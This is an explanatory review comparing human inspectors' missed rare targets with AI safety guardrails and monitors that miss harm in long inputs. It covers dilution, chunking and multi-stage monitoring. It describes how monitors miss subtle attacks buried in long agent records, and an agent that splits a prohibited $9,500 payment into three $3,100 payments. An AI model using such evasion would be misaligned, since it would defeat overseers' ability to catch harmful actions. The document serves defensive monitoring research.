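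The threshold may also explain some of the 88%. The attention-weighted probe flagged none of the 812 harmless long inputs, so long inputs may simply have received lower scores in general. If so, a looser threshold for long text would have caught some of the missed attacks. With no false alarms, we can't calculate d' and find out. (The paper's text blames this design for flagging too much in long inputs, but its results show missed attacks.)

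Kramár and colleagues also prompted language models to act as classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of short attacks and 6% of long ones, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 11% and 55%. The short and long sets contained different requests, so Flash's small improvement means little, but Flash clearly did not get much worse on long text. The attacks were explicit requests for help, which are probably easier to detect than the subtle actions Martin and Roger hid in agents' records.

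Developers have a practical reason to train on short text. Training on long inputs was 22 times as expensive for Kramár and colleagues, because the internal numbers for so many tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory.

Long training examples also have to contain harm similar to what the check will later need to detect. Martin and Roger fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on records of up to 65,000 tokens with one-line attacks inserted. It became much better at finding very similar attacks but showed no reliable improvement on subtler ones. Training it to find breaches of a spending policy in artificial company logs made it worse at finding the subtler attacks. Kramár and colleagues' 1% may therefore be optimistic for attacks that look less out of place than a request for hacking help in the middle of someone's code.

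### Position and distance

Under dilution, a hundred tokens with a given score get the same share of attention at the start, middle or end of a request. But LongGuard's guardrails caught far more harm at the two ends of a long request than in the middle. Dilution can't explain that difference unless the scores depend on position.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the format of conversations is responsible. People tend to put instructions at the start or end of a message, so a guardrail may learn to weight those positions more heavily. The start of a model's response often shows whether the model is complying with a request, which would explain why guardrails detected harmful responses best when the harmful text came first.

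Some of the advantage of copies must come from position, because an input full of copies has harmful text at both ends, whereas the padded inputs had it in the middle three times out of five. Comparing inputs full of copies only with padded inputs that have the harmful passage at the start would remove much of this problem.

Distance can matter even without dilution. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed filler between the information needed for a problem and the question about it, then blocked all attention to the filler. The model could attend to exactly the same text as in the short version, but with a larger gap between the information and the question.

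Performance still fell with 30,000 blocked tokens. Llama-3.1-8B lost 20 points on school mathematics problems, 21 on a general knowledge test and 50 on a programming test. Mistral-7B lost 15, 12 and 8 points on the same tests. Du and colleagues suspect that training biases models towards certain positions, which would be another form of the mismatch between training on short text and use on long text.

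In a related experiment, the researchers put blank spaces before the problem, so the information stayed next to the question. Accuracy on reasoning tasks still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, both small models from 2024 or earlier. Three larger commercial models generally lost less when the researchers put blank spaces between the information and the question, and Gemini 2.0 improved on the mathematics problems.

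The same method would suit guardrails. A tester could run each harmful and harmless passage alone, then with blocked padding, then with visible padding. Any drop in performance when blocked padding is added would be due to length and position, and any further drop when the padding is made visible would be due to dilution and distraction. Unlike copying the passage, this method doesn't change the amount of harmful evidence.

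### Is the loss special to safety?

Models also get worse at ordinary tasks in long text. For *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma gave 18 models simple tasks whose difficulty stayed constant while the input grew, and their performance declined throughout. When answering questions about a user's past conversations, the models did much better with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens) than with the full history (about 113,000). Chroma sells software that retrieves relevant text for models, so it benefits from this conclusion, but it published the code for the tests.

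Two of Chroma's findings may carry over to safety. Models' performance fell faster with length when the question was less similar in meaning to the sentence that answered it. Implied harm may likewise become hard to detect at shorter lengths than explicit harm does, as in Martin and Roger's records. The models also did worse when the surrounding text was coherent than when its sentences were in random order. Tests that use scrambled padding could therefore underestimate how much performance drops in real documents.

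Unlike LongGuard, Chroma found no notable effect of position when models had to retrieve a single sentence. Models therefore do not always handle the middle of a long text worse than the rest.

Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, but some questions became harder and others easier. On one benchmark, accuracy fell by 12 points, after an adjustment for chance, on the tenth of questions where it fell most. For Mistral Large 3, average accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by 3 points, while accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 53.

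These two studies seem to disagree about whether long text lowers average performance because they tested different tasks. Zhang and colleagues put the whole question after the added text, so their models could ignore the addition, whereas Chroma's models had to find something inside the text, as a guardrail must.

Even 10 made-up tokens flipped some answers, though that is far too little text to cause much dilution. The questions affected by 10 tokens were largely different from those affected by 10,000. Some of what looks like dilution at short lengths may therefore be general instability, which could help explain why a single retrieved document changed many guardrail verdicts in She and colleagues' test and further documents made little difference.

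Instability alone would not explain why the added documents caused far more new misses than new catches. A likely reason is that a guardrail answers "safe" by default when it finds no evidence of harm, whereas a model that misses the evidence in a multiple-choice question may choose any option. A general weakness with long text would then appear as a specific failure to flag harm.

However, not every check defaults to "safe". In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang and colleagues found that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave higher suspicion scores to harmless records than to malicious ones. Dilution can narrow the gap between the two scores but can't reverse their order, so those monitors must have been responding to something else in the long records, perhaps the larger number of actions that could look suspicious.

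Most of this evidence suggests that safety checks weaken because models handle long text less well in general, and that training the checks on short text makes the problem worse. Researchers could test this directly by having the same model detect something harmless, such as a cooking recipe, in the same padding. If its accuracy started at the same level for recipes and threats and fell at the same rate as the padding grew, the problem would have little to do with safety.

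### Outweighed evidence and unfinished searches

People often miss rare targets because their eyes never reach them or they stop searching too soon. A guardrail that classifies a whole text can't fail in these ways. Its attention heads compute a score for every token in their range, and it can't stop halfway and output "safe". The nearest equivalent occurs when a text exceeds the model's length limit and the software cuts off the end.

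A guardrail's miss is more like that of a radiologist who looks straight at a tumour and doesn't report it, though even this comparison is loose. The radiologist judges one spot at a time, while the guardrail gives one result for the whole text, so harmless text far from the harmful passage can change that result.

Agents that search for information are more like human searchers, because they decide when to stop. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that long contexts lead these agents to give premature, uncertain answers. A monitor could fail in the same way if it opens an agent's files one by one, but not if it receives the whole record at once.

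Eye tracking can show whether a person looked at a target they missed. A tester can similarly check whether a model can retrieve the relevant text by asking the model to repeat it. Du and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems word for word from inputs of 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them was 24% lower than in short inputs. If a guardrail's underlying model can quote the harmful sentence but still classifies the text as safe, telling it to search more thoroughly is unlikely to help.

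## What has worked for human inspectors

Urging made no difference to Mackworth's observers, and later attempts to make people search more thoroughly have mostly failed too. The measures that have worked usually change how often people expect targets to appear, or add a second judgment. Rest breaks are the most familiar measure, but the evidence that they help professional inspectors is surprisingly weak.

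### Breaks and rotation

The European rule that makes airport screeners stop after 20 minutes is meant to counter the vigilance decrement. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the rule is probably based on laboratory vigilance studies rather than research on baggage screening. CASRA (2018) adds that the rule is hard to follow where screeners work in a room away from the checkpoint, because they can't easily rotate to another job.

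To test whether breaks help, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, had 71 professional screeners inspect X-ray images of cabin bags for an hour. One group took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of work, and the other worked straight through. Everyone took the test twice, a few weeks apart. Half the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one test, and one in eight did in the other.

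Neither group of screeners got worse over the hour, and the group with breaks did no better than the group without. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners were warming up. Breaks did reduce the distress that screeners reported afterwards, which may be a good enough reason to keep them.

The screeners' criterion did change between the first and second 20 minutes, but fatigue would not explain the pattern. They became stricter when one bag in eight held a weapon and more lenient when half the bags did. The researchers had told them how common weapons would be, but they seem to have needed some experience of the rate before they fully adjusted to it. A tester who used only the lower rate would have seen the criterion become stricter and could easily have mistaken this for a vigilance decrement.

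The experiment also showed a problem with d' in X-ray screening. It came out higher when weapons were rare, although screeners are unlikely to recognise weapons better because they see fewer of them. The likely reason is that the two evidence curves aren't equally wide. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, examine an alternative that allows for this:

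dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the harmful curve. When s is 1, the formula reduces to d'. In the one-hour experiment s was about 0.65, so d' is only a rough guide to how well X-ray screeners perform, especially when base rates differ.

Results from a working airport were similar, except when screeners worked fast. In the four-month field study, Buser and colleagues found that the hit rate on projected weapons held steady in sessions of up to an hour when screeners inspected bags at a slow or average pace, but fell over time at a fast one. Meuter and Lacherez had found the same pattern at another airport in 2016. When screeners there inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

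Breaks may therefore help more in busy periods. At the airport in the four-month study, only about 15% of images came at a high pace, so preventing busy periods would hardly have changed the overall hit rate. Screeners in the long sessions caught 85.5% of the projected weapons on average, and those who kept to 20 minutes caught 85.7%. Hit rates differed far more between individual screeners than between these two groups.

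### Reading mammograms in the opposite order

In England, two people read each woman's mammograms. They work through batches of about 35 women, normally in the same order. If both tire towards the end, they will tend to miss cancers in the same women. Having one reader start from the other end should then help, because at least one would be fresh for every case.

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this idea on 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. The researchers had estimated from past records that using opposite orders might find one more cancer per 2,000 women, and they planned the trial to be large enough to detect that gain (*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening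 (CO-OPS)*, 2014).

The two readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The margin of error for the difference runs from two fewer to four more cancers found per 10,000 women, which excludes the expected gain of five. Opposite orders could only have helped by making the readers disagree more often, and the rate of disagreement did not rise.

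The reversal might have failed even if readers do tire, because at most centres, for example, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. But the 16 centres that hid the decision saw no gain either. When the researchers looked directly for a decline, they found that a reader had almost the same odds of detecting a cancer in the 40th woman of a batch as in the first (odds ratio 0.99, margin of error 0.93 to 1.05).

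Fatigue within a batch is therefore unlikely to explain many of the cancers that these readers missed. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for most of the decline seen in laboratory studies to appear. Fatigue over a whole day is harder to rule out. Based on the published counts, the detection rate was 0.85% whether a batch was the first that both readers read that day or one that both read later, but nobody assigned the readers' working hours, so tired readers may have stopped reading.

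Readers did become less willing to call women back for more tests. In an analysis that the researchers added after the trial, readers recalled 6.4% of women at the start of a batch and 4.6% at the 40th position. Part of the fall came from differences in the women's ages and screening histories. Since detection hardly changed, most of the drop in recalls must have been among healthy women. If readers found cancer in about 0.8% of women throughout the batch, these figures imply that d' rose by about 0.2 and c by about 0.1.

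Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that a stricter threshold does little harm if readers start out recalling women on minimal signs of cancer. The trial could not measure the effects of rarity, because cancers were rare at every position. Rarity could have made readers miss a steady share of cancers from the first woman to the last.

### Practice with common targets

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried to change what people expected to find. Volunteers searched simulated bags for guns and knives, which were rare, and got no feedback. Partway through, they did a short burst of searches in which half the bags contained a weapon and they got feedback after every answer. Afterward, they missed fewer of the rare weapons.

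Caruso and colleagues report that the burst made the volunteers' criterion more lenient, and that this lasted into the next block of searches with rare targets. Only the burst included feedback, so people probably used it to estimate how common weapons were in general. If so, the method corrects a strict criterion by making people overestimate the base rate, and we would expect some additional false alarms.

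Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, repeated the test with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 10% of the displays. One group did a burst of 50 extra displays with feedback, half containing a T. The other group did 50 "probe trials", which were extra displays with feedback that all contained a T and were scattered through the task. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

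The next experiment tested whether probe trials help people find only the exact targets they contain, which would limit the trials' usefulness. The researchers had 160 people look for either a T or an O and varied how often each letter appeared in the probes.

| Share of probes that contained the target | Gain in hit rate for that target, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0% | none |
| 20% | 0.25 |
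| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

People who saw only Ts in the probes found more of the ordinary Ts but no more Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment, with 32 people, helps to explain why. Probes raised the overall hit rate from 68% to 76%. People looked sooner at items that resembled the common probe, but they looked at no more items before answering "absent". The share of targets they missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at and still missed did not reliably change.

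In the last experiment, people found more of the common probe target even when the probes came without feedback. How often a target appears seems to matter most. Feedback may help people find the less common target, perhaps because it makes them notice probes they missed.

Becker and colleagues think probes probably improve sensitivity, because hits rose without a rise in false alarms. But false alarms were so rare that a looser criterion could have produced almost the same result. With a hit rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, loosening the criterion alone until hits reached 76% would raise false alarms only to about 1.8%, or about one more per person in the 120 ordinary displays without a target. The eye movements are better evidence that something other than the criterion changed, but they show a change in where people looked, not in how well they recognised what they saw.

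Probes also take up a lot of time. In the experiments with two letters, they made up a quarter of all displays and raised the share containing a target from 20% to 40%. Airports and hospitals are unlikely to spend that much of their inspection time on known targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting catch trials, which also contain known targets, did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

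### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports already use something like probe trials. Threat image projection, or TIP, adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. The screener gets immediate feedback on whether a projected weapon was present. If one was, the screener inspects the bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat.

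Threat image projection (TIP) inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images that airport screeners check, then tells the screeners whether they caught them. It is meant to counter the low-prevalence effect by making weapons less rare, and the feedback should also keep screeners interested. Airports also use the results to decide who needs more training. Most of the research concerns this use, so we know more about whether TIP measures performance than about whether it improves it.

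There is little field evidence of improvement. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection (TIP) compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said TIP made the job more engaging. But airports that adopt a new system may differ from others in training or staffing, and much of the performance data is secret.

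There is better evidence that threat image projection (TIP) measures the ability to detect real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected images of weapons shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation above average had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching the item, or about an 85% chance.

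Screeners may learn the projected images instead of getting better at finding weapons. The airport had a library of about 1,000 images for each of its two types of X-ray machine, and each item appeared in four images, from different angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The average screener saw 345 projected weapons every six months, so someone who stayed for several years would have seen many items repeatedly.

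The average TIP hit rate rose over the four years, to around 90% or more. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. TIP results predicted success against real items, so they can't reflect memory alone, but the rise over time could still have come from familiarity. The airport could test this by projecting entirely new images and checking whether the hit rate falls.

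Projected weapons can also be easier to notice than real ones. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners thought about a third of the TIP images looked unrealistic. Screeners who only ever see projected weapons may also assume that a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no projected weapon. Covert tests with real items help prevent this.

The probe experiments suggest that the mix of images also matters. Bombs made up more than 60% of this airport's libraries. If TIP works as probe trials do, it should help screeners most with bombs like those in the libraries and least with a new kind of weapon. We also can't say whether TIP changes d' or c, because the usual version records only hits. A version that shows complete prerecorded bags, some of them harmless, can also measure false alarms.

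### Measures that failed or only moved the criterion

People miss many rare targets by never looking at them, but *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports essentially no benefit across six experiments from showing people where they haven't looked. In one of the six, people did better when they saw the unsearched areas after giving a first answer, but this improvement disappeared in a near-copy of the experiment. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reached the same conclusion.

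Becker and colleagues list other interventions that failed. A compulsory delay before answering did not remove the low-prevalence effect, and showing each display in two halves did not reduce it. Filming people raised their overall detection rate but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect.

Changing the question eliminated the low-prevalence effect. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. When there was a target, people often picked it, no matter how rare targets were. But they also had to pick something in every display without a target, which at an airport would mean searching every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore also asked whether the chosen item was a target, and the effect returned. Apparently people could pick out a rare target and then decide that it wasn't one, as we would expect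 if rarity makes their criterion stricter.

Schwark and colleagues changed people's criterion by falsely telling them that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. People became more lenient and found more of the rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports a benefit from false feedback. However, an employer would have to keep misleading its staff to use this method, and a more lenient criterion generally brings more false alarms.

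### A second human reader

Double reading catches cancers that only one of the two readers misses, whatever the cause. That reader may have been tired, expected no cancer or pressed the wrong key.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* examined 99,013 mammograms from the Netherlands, where the second reader did not know the first reader's decision. The first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader recalled another 612 and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. The other 530 were women without cancer, about 6.5 for each additional cancer found, compared with 3.8 for each cancer found by the first reader.

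To estimate d' and c, we also need to know how many cancers both readers missed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that double reading in Germany detected roughly 71% of cancers. If the Dutch pairs detected the same share, the first reader's hit rate was about 63%, and adding the second reader raised d' from about 2.3 to 2.4 and lowered c from about 0.8 to 0.7.

On the same assumption, the second reader found only about 22% of the cancers that the first had missed. If their misses were independent, an equally good second reader would have found about 63%, so the readers mostly missed the same cancers. Two readers would rarely both have a momentary lapse on the same woman, so most of these cancers were probably hard to see or had not yet developed when the women were screened.

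The number of false alarms depends on how disagreements between the two readers are settled. Recalling every woman whom either reader flags makes the combined criterion looser than one reader's alone. English centres instead send disagreements to a third reader or a group, which can make it stricter. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, the two readers each recalled 3.6% to 3.9% of women who had been screened before, but the final recall rate was 3.0%.

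It is less clear whether double reading reduces the effect of rarity itself. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs missed fewer rare targets than single readers, but Wolfe's group found that using pairs did not reduce the effect. The same paper mentions that having two people each search for a different type of target also reduced misses in the laboratory.

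### Software that sorts mammograms

Early software for marking suspicious areas could roughly replace the second reader, but readers using it recalled more women. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a 2008 study in which one reader with the software found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women and two readers without it found 7.06. The reader with the software recalled 3.9% of women, compared with 3.4% for the pair.

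The Swedish MASAI trial tested a newer approach, in which an AI program gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also gave the radiologists decision support while they read. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January, reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, which include cancers that the readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. AI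 support was no worse than double reading on this measure, but the 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

Other results were more clearly in favour of AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| d' | 3.0 | 2.8 |
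| c | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports 44% less reading work for radiologists. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the next two rows, and the last two follow from them.

Most of the gain in the second row comes from finding more cancers at screening, not from fewer interval cancers. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the share found at screening would still have risen to about 78%. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and finding those would raise the percentage without helping anyone. The European panel thinks this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

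### Could a higher base rate explain the AI gain?

Sorting the mammograms also changes how common cancer is in each pile. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings than if they had read every case twice, which means they read about 12% of cases twice and the rest once. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of cancers found at screening and 45% of interval cancers. If the same percentages held in the Swedish trial, cancer was present in about 5% of the high-risk pile and 0.2% of the rest, compared with 0.8% overall.

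If radiologists know this, they should recall women more readily from the high-risk pile and less readily from the rest. Suppose they keep the control group's d' of 2.8, but lower c by 0.3 in the high-risk pile and raise it by 0.07 elsewhere. Overall, they would catch 80% of cancers and wrongly recall 1.5% of healthy women, which is almost exactly the trial's result with AI.

A change in expectations could therefore raise the overall d' even if no radiologist became better at reading mammograms. Loosening the criterion where cancer is common gains many hits, and tightening it slightly elsewhere avoids enough false alarms to offset the extra ones. The calculation overstates this effect, though, because it assumes that the program and the radiologists make independent errors, when the same cancers will often be easy for both to detect. It also ignores the difference between one reader and two.

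We can't tell from MASAI how much of the gain came from the base rate, because the trial introduced the sorting and the decision support together. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that changed expectations aren't necessary for a gain. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each case without seeing the AI's results, and a case with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. The AI couldn't have changed the first two readers' expectations, although it could have affected the discussion.

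Researchers could test the effect of the base rate directly by giving radiologists the same cases sorted by risk and in random order, without showing scores or marks. If the radiologists found more of the cancers in the high-risk cases when the cases were sorted, the higher base rate would be responsible. The researchers should also count misses in the low-risk pile, where cancer is about a quarter as common as usual and only one radiologist reads each case.

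England has started recruiting for EDITH, a trial of AI-assisted breast screening that will add field evidence from nearly 700,000 women over three years.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Failure targeted | Effect on d' or c | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks every 20 minutes | Decline over a watch | None found over an hour of baggage screening | Moderate: one experiment with professionals, and a field study in which hits fell only at a high pace |
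| Opposite reading orders | Decline over a batch | No gain in detection | Strong: a randomised trial of 1.2 million women |
| Bursts of common targets with feedback | Rarity | c falls | Moderate in the laboratory, untested at work |
| Probe trials | Rarity | More hits, but d' and c are hard to separate | Four laboratory experiments by one team, all with letters |
| Threat image projection | Rarity and low motivation | Unknown, because false alarms are usually not counted | Weak as a remedy, good as a measure of performance |
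| False feedback | Rarity | c falls | Laboratory only |
| Eye-movement feedback | Incomplete search | No reliable benefit | Consistent failures in the laboratory |
| Double reading | Any miss that the readers don't share | d' rises slightly, and c depends on how they settle disagreements | Good: large records from routine screening |
| AI sorting with decision support | Misses of any kind, and workload | d' rises by about 0.2 and c falls by about 0.1 | Strong for the whole package, weak on which part of it works |

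## Choosing and checking a remedy for a language model

The operator has to choose a remedy based on what the tests found, because measures that work by changing what human inspectors expect may not help a guardrail that starts each text with a fresh context. If most of the loss disappears when the harmful share stays constant, the operator should raise the harmful share of the text the guardrail reads at one time. If the criterion has become stricter in long texts, the operator can move the threshold. Some failures occur simply because the rule the model should follow is no longer in its context.

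### Splitting long text into pieces

To counter dilution, chunking software cuts a text into pieces of, say, 128 words, and the guardrail judges each piece in a fresh context. If the guardrail flags any piece, the software flags the whole text. A 100-word harmful passage is 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but most of a 128-word piece, unless a cut splits it.

Chen and colleagues recommend that the guardrail check the whole text first and that any flag be final. If there is no flag, the software splits the text into chunks of the size that worked best in earlier tests on texts of that length. Choosing the size by text length adds little, since one fixed setting produced about 20 points of the 22-point average gain.

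The researchers tested six guardrails on five benchmarks. They scored three benchmarks by F1, the harmonic mean of the hit rate and precision, and the other two by hit rate because those contained only harmful inputs. Leaving those two out doesn't change the average gain from chunking.

| Guardrail | Gain from chunking (points) | Gain from attention sharpening (points) |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 | 40 | 27 |
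| NemotronGuard V2 | 40 | 28 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26 | 11 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 23 | 6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict mode) | 2 | 2 |
| PolyGuard | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 22 | 13 |

Guardrails that already scored well gained almost nothing from splitting the text. PolyGuard flagged a third of harmless inputs even at the shortest length, so splitting a text probably gives it too many chances to be wrong. About 18 of the 23 points that YuFeng-XGuard gained came from one benchmark, on which it had mostly failed to give a readable verdict when it read the whole text.

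Attention sharpening, the second remedy, changes how the guardrail calculates attention. The researchers chose the attention heads that most consistently favoured harmful passages and divided their scores by a number below 1 before applying softmax. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the difference between two scores, which squares the ratio of their weights. A harmful token that had 20 times the weight of a harmless one would now have 400 times the weight. A 100-token harmful passage among 40,000 harmless tokens would then get about 50% of that head's attention instead of 5%.

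Sharpening takes less computation than chunking on long texts. At the longest length, the guardrail processed 1.8 times as many tokens as in a single reading, compared with 2.9 times for chunking. But sharpening's best setting at that length reached an F1 of only 56, compared with 78 for chunking and 40 for no remedy. Sharpening also requires access to the attention heads, which operators don't have if they can use the model only as an online service.

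We can estimate d' and c from the precision, F1 and false-alarm rates on the main LongGuard benchmark. These estimates are rough because they use averages over six guardrails and all lengths.

| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | about 55% | 17% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Sharpening | about 73% | 22% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Chunking | about 85% | 29% | 1.6 | −0.2 |

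Chunking made the guardrails better at distinguishing harmful from harmless texts, but it also made them flag more readily. At the original sensitivity (d'), loosening the threshold alone until hits reached 85% would have raised false alarms to about 48%, so chunking did more than shift the threshold.

### The cost in false alarms

Each additional piece a guardrail checks is another chance for a false alarm. If the guardrail wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 73% of harmless documents with 64 pieces (1 − 0.98^64).

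Real errors are not independent, and some documents are much more likely than others to cause them. In LongGuard, the average false-alarm rate was 14% when the text fitted in one piece, 35% or 44% with 64 pieces, depending on their size, and 75% with 512 pieces. The 14% is high because many of the harmless passages were deliberately difficult. If we treat the added pieces as independent, the rise from 14% to 35% or 44% implies that each one caused a false alarm about 0.4% to 0.7% of the time.

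Those added pieces came from LongGuard's pre-screened Wikipedia text, so chunking probably costs more on a customer's unscreened documents.

Chen and colleagues also tested chunking with real conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia as padding. The average F1 rose from 47 to 71 in conversations, from 68 to 80 in code, and from 57 to 74 in Chinese. They didn't report false-alarm rates for these tests, and F1 is a poor substitute. About half of the inputs were harmful, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score 67. The 71 for conversations could come from 70% hits with 27% false alarms, or from 85% hits with 54% false alarms. These tests therefore support the claim that chunking finds more harm in ordinary text, but they don't show how it affects the false-alarm rate there.

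An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence to flag each piece, but this also lowers the hit rate. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) analyses the same problem in software that decides when to remind an AI agent of something. If the overall false-alarm rate must stay fixed while the number of comparisons grows, the best achievable hit rate falls.

Suppose an operator will accept false alarms on 2% of documents. If each document has 64 independent pieces, the false-alarm rate for each piece has to be about 0.03%. The table shows the resulting hit rates, assuming that one piece is harmful and that the evidence for harmful and harmless pieces follows bell curves of equal width.

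| What the guardrail reads | d' | Harmful documents caught |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 1 | 15% |
| 64 pieces | 2 | 10% |
| 64 pieces | 3 | 35% |

Doubling d' from 1 to 2 isn't enough to make chunking worthwhile in this example. Correlated errors and easy harmless text would make the result less severe, but an operator with a strict limit on false alarms should still use larger pieces or have a stronger model recheck the flagged ones.

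*RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026), presented at the language-processing conference ACL, combines the results for separate segments more carefully. A program first works out how the segments of a long text relate to one another. An existing guardrail then scores each segment, and the method combines the scores step by step according to those relations. A flag on a paragraph that describes a scam could then count for less if the next paragraph warns readers about it. Zhang and Wan report better detection on several benchmarks and significantly fewer false alarms, without retraining the guardrails. This is more promising than better detection alone, because simply flagging more text could also raise detection but would have increased false alarms.

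### Harm that no single piece contains

Chunking works best when one passage is harmful by itself. If the harm comes from a combination of passages, each chunk may be harmless. *Paranoid Monitors* includes a case in which an agent makes three payments of $3,100, separated by ordinary messages, instead of one prohibited payment of $9,500. A guardrail that checks one payment at a time has nothing to flag. Overlapping the chunks would help when a passage is split between them, but not when the payments are thousands of words apart.

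Yang and colleagues tested a two-stage alternative. One model reads the whole record and lists the relevant facts, such as who received how much, without judging them. A second model receives only this list and rates how suspicious the agent is on a scale from 1 to 5. Without the list, harmful and harmless records of more than 50,000 tokens had received about the same average rating. With it, the averages differed by more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation.

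Part of that gain may come from better instructions. The researchers wrote a separate prompt for each kind of violation, telling the first model which facts to extract, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for suspicious behaviour. An operator rarely knows in advance which violation to expect. The neutral list also sometimes made the split payments look harmless to the second model. The weakest model tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder cases.

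An operator of a chatbot that looks up documents can avoid some of the problem by checking the user's query before adding anything to it. The guardrail then gives the verdict it would give in short text, although the combined text may still need its own check if the documents change what the query means. She et al. tried two other remedies for guardrails that read the query and documents together, and both brought only minor improvements.

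### Reminders and repeated review of agent records

Martin and Roger tried two ways of helping a monitor with records of hundreds of thousands of tokens. The first was to insert, after every tool call, a reminder to look for harmful actions. The reminders helped the monitor catch obvious harmful actions but not subtle ones that had 300,000 tokens of harmless activity on each side.

Reminders may help because they put the instruction close to the action. These monitors could recognise the obvious actions when the record ended immediately afterwards. If a monitor can't recognise a subtle action even when the record ends right after it, a reminder won't help.

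The second method was repeated review, in which the monitor reads the whole record up to and including each action, so that every action is the latest one in some review. More frequent reviews improved detection, but they use many more tokens. If an agent takes 500 actions of 1,000 tokens each, reading the finished record once takes 500,000 tokens. Reviewing after every action takes about 125 million, and after every tenth action about 13 million. Each review can also raise a false alarm, though the monitor will often make the same errors on overlapping text.

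Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mostly improved its detection of attacks that resembled its training examples, and making the artificial training logs more varied didn't help. Martin and Roger think better post-training could still help, and training on long examples did help one of Kramár and colleagues' probes.

### Carrying warning signs through a conversation

Earlier text in a conversation may be what makes a later request dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A separate model writes them, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in the same conversation.

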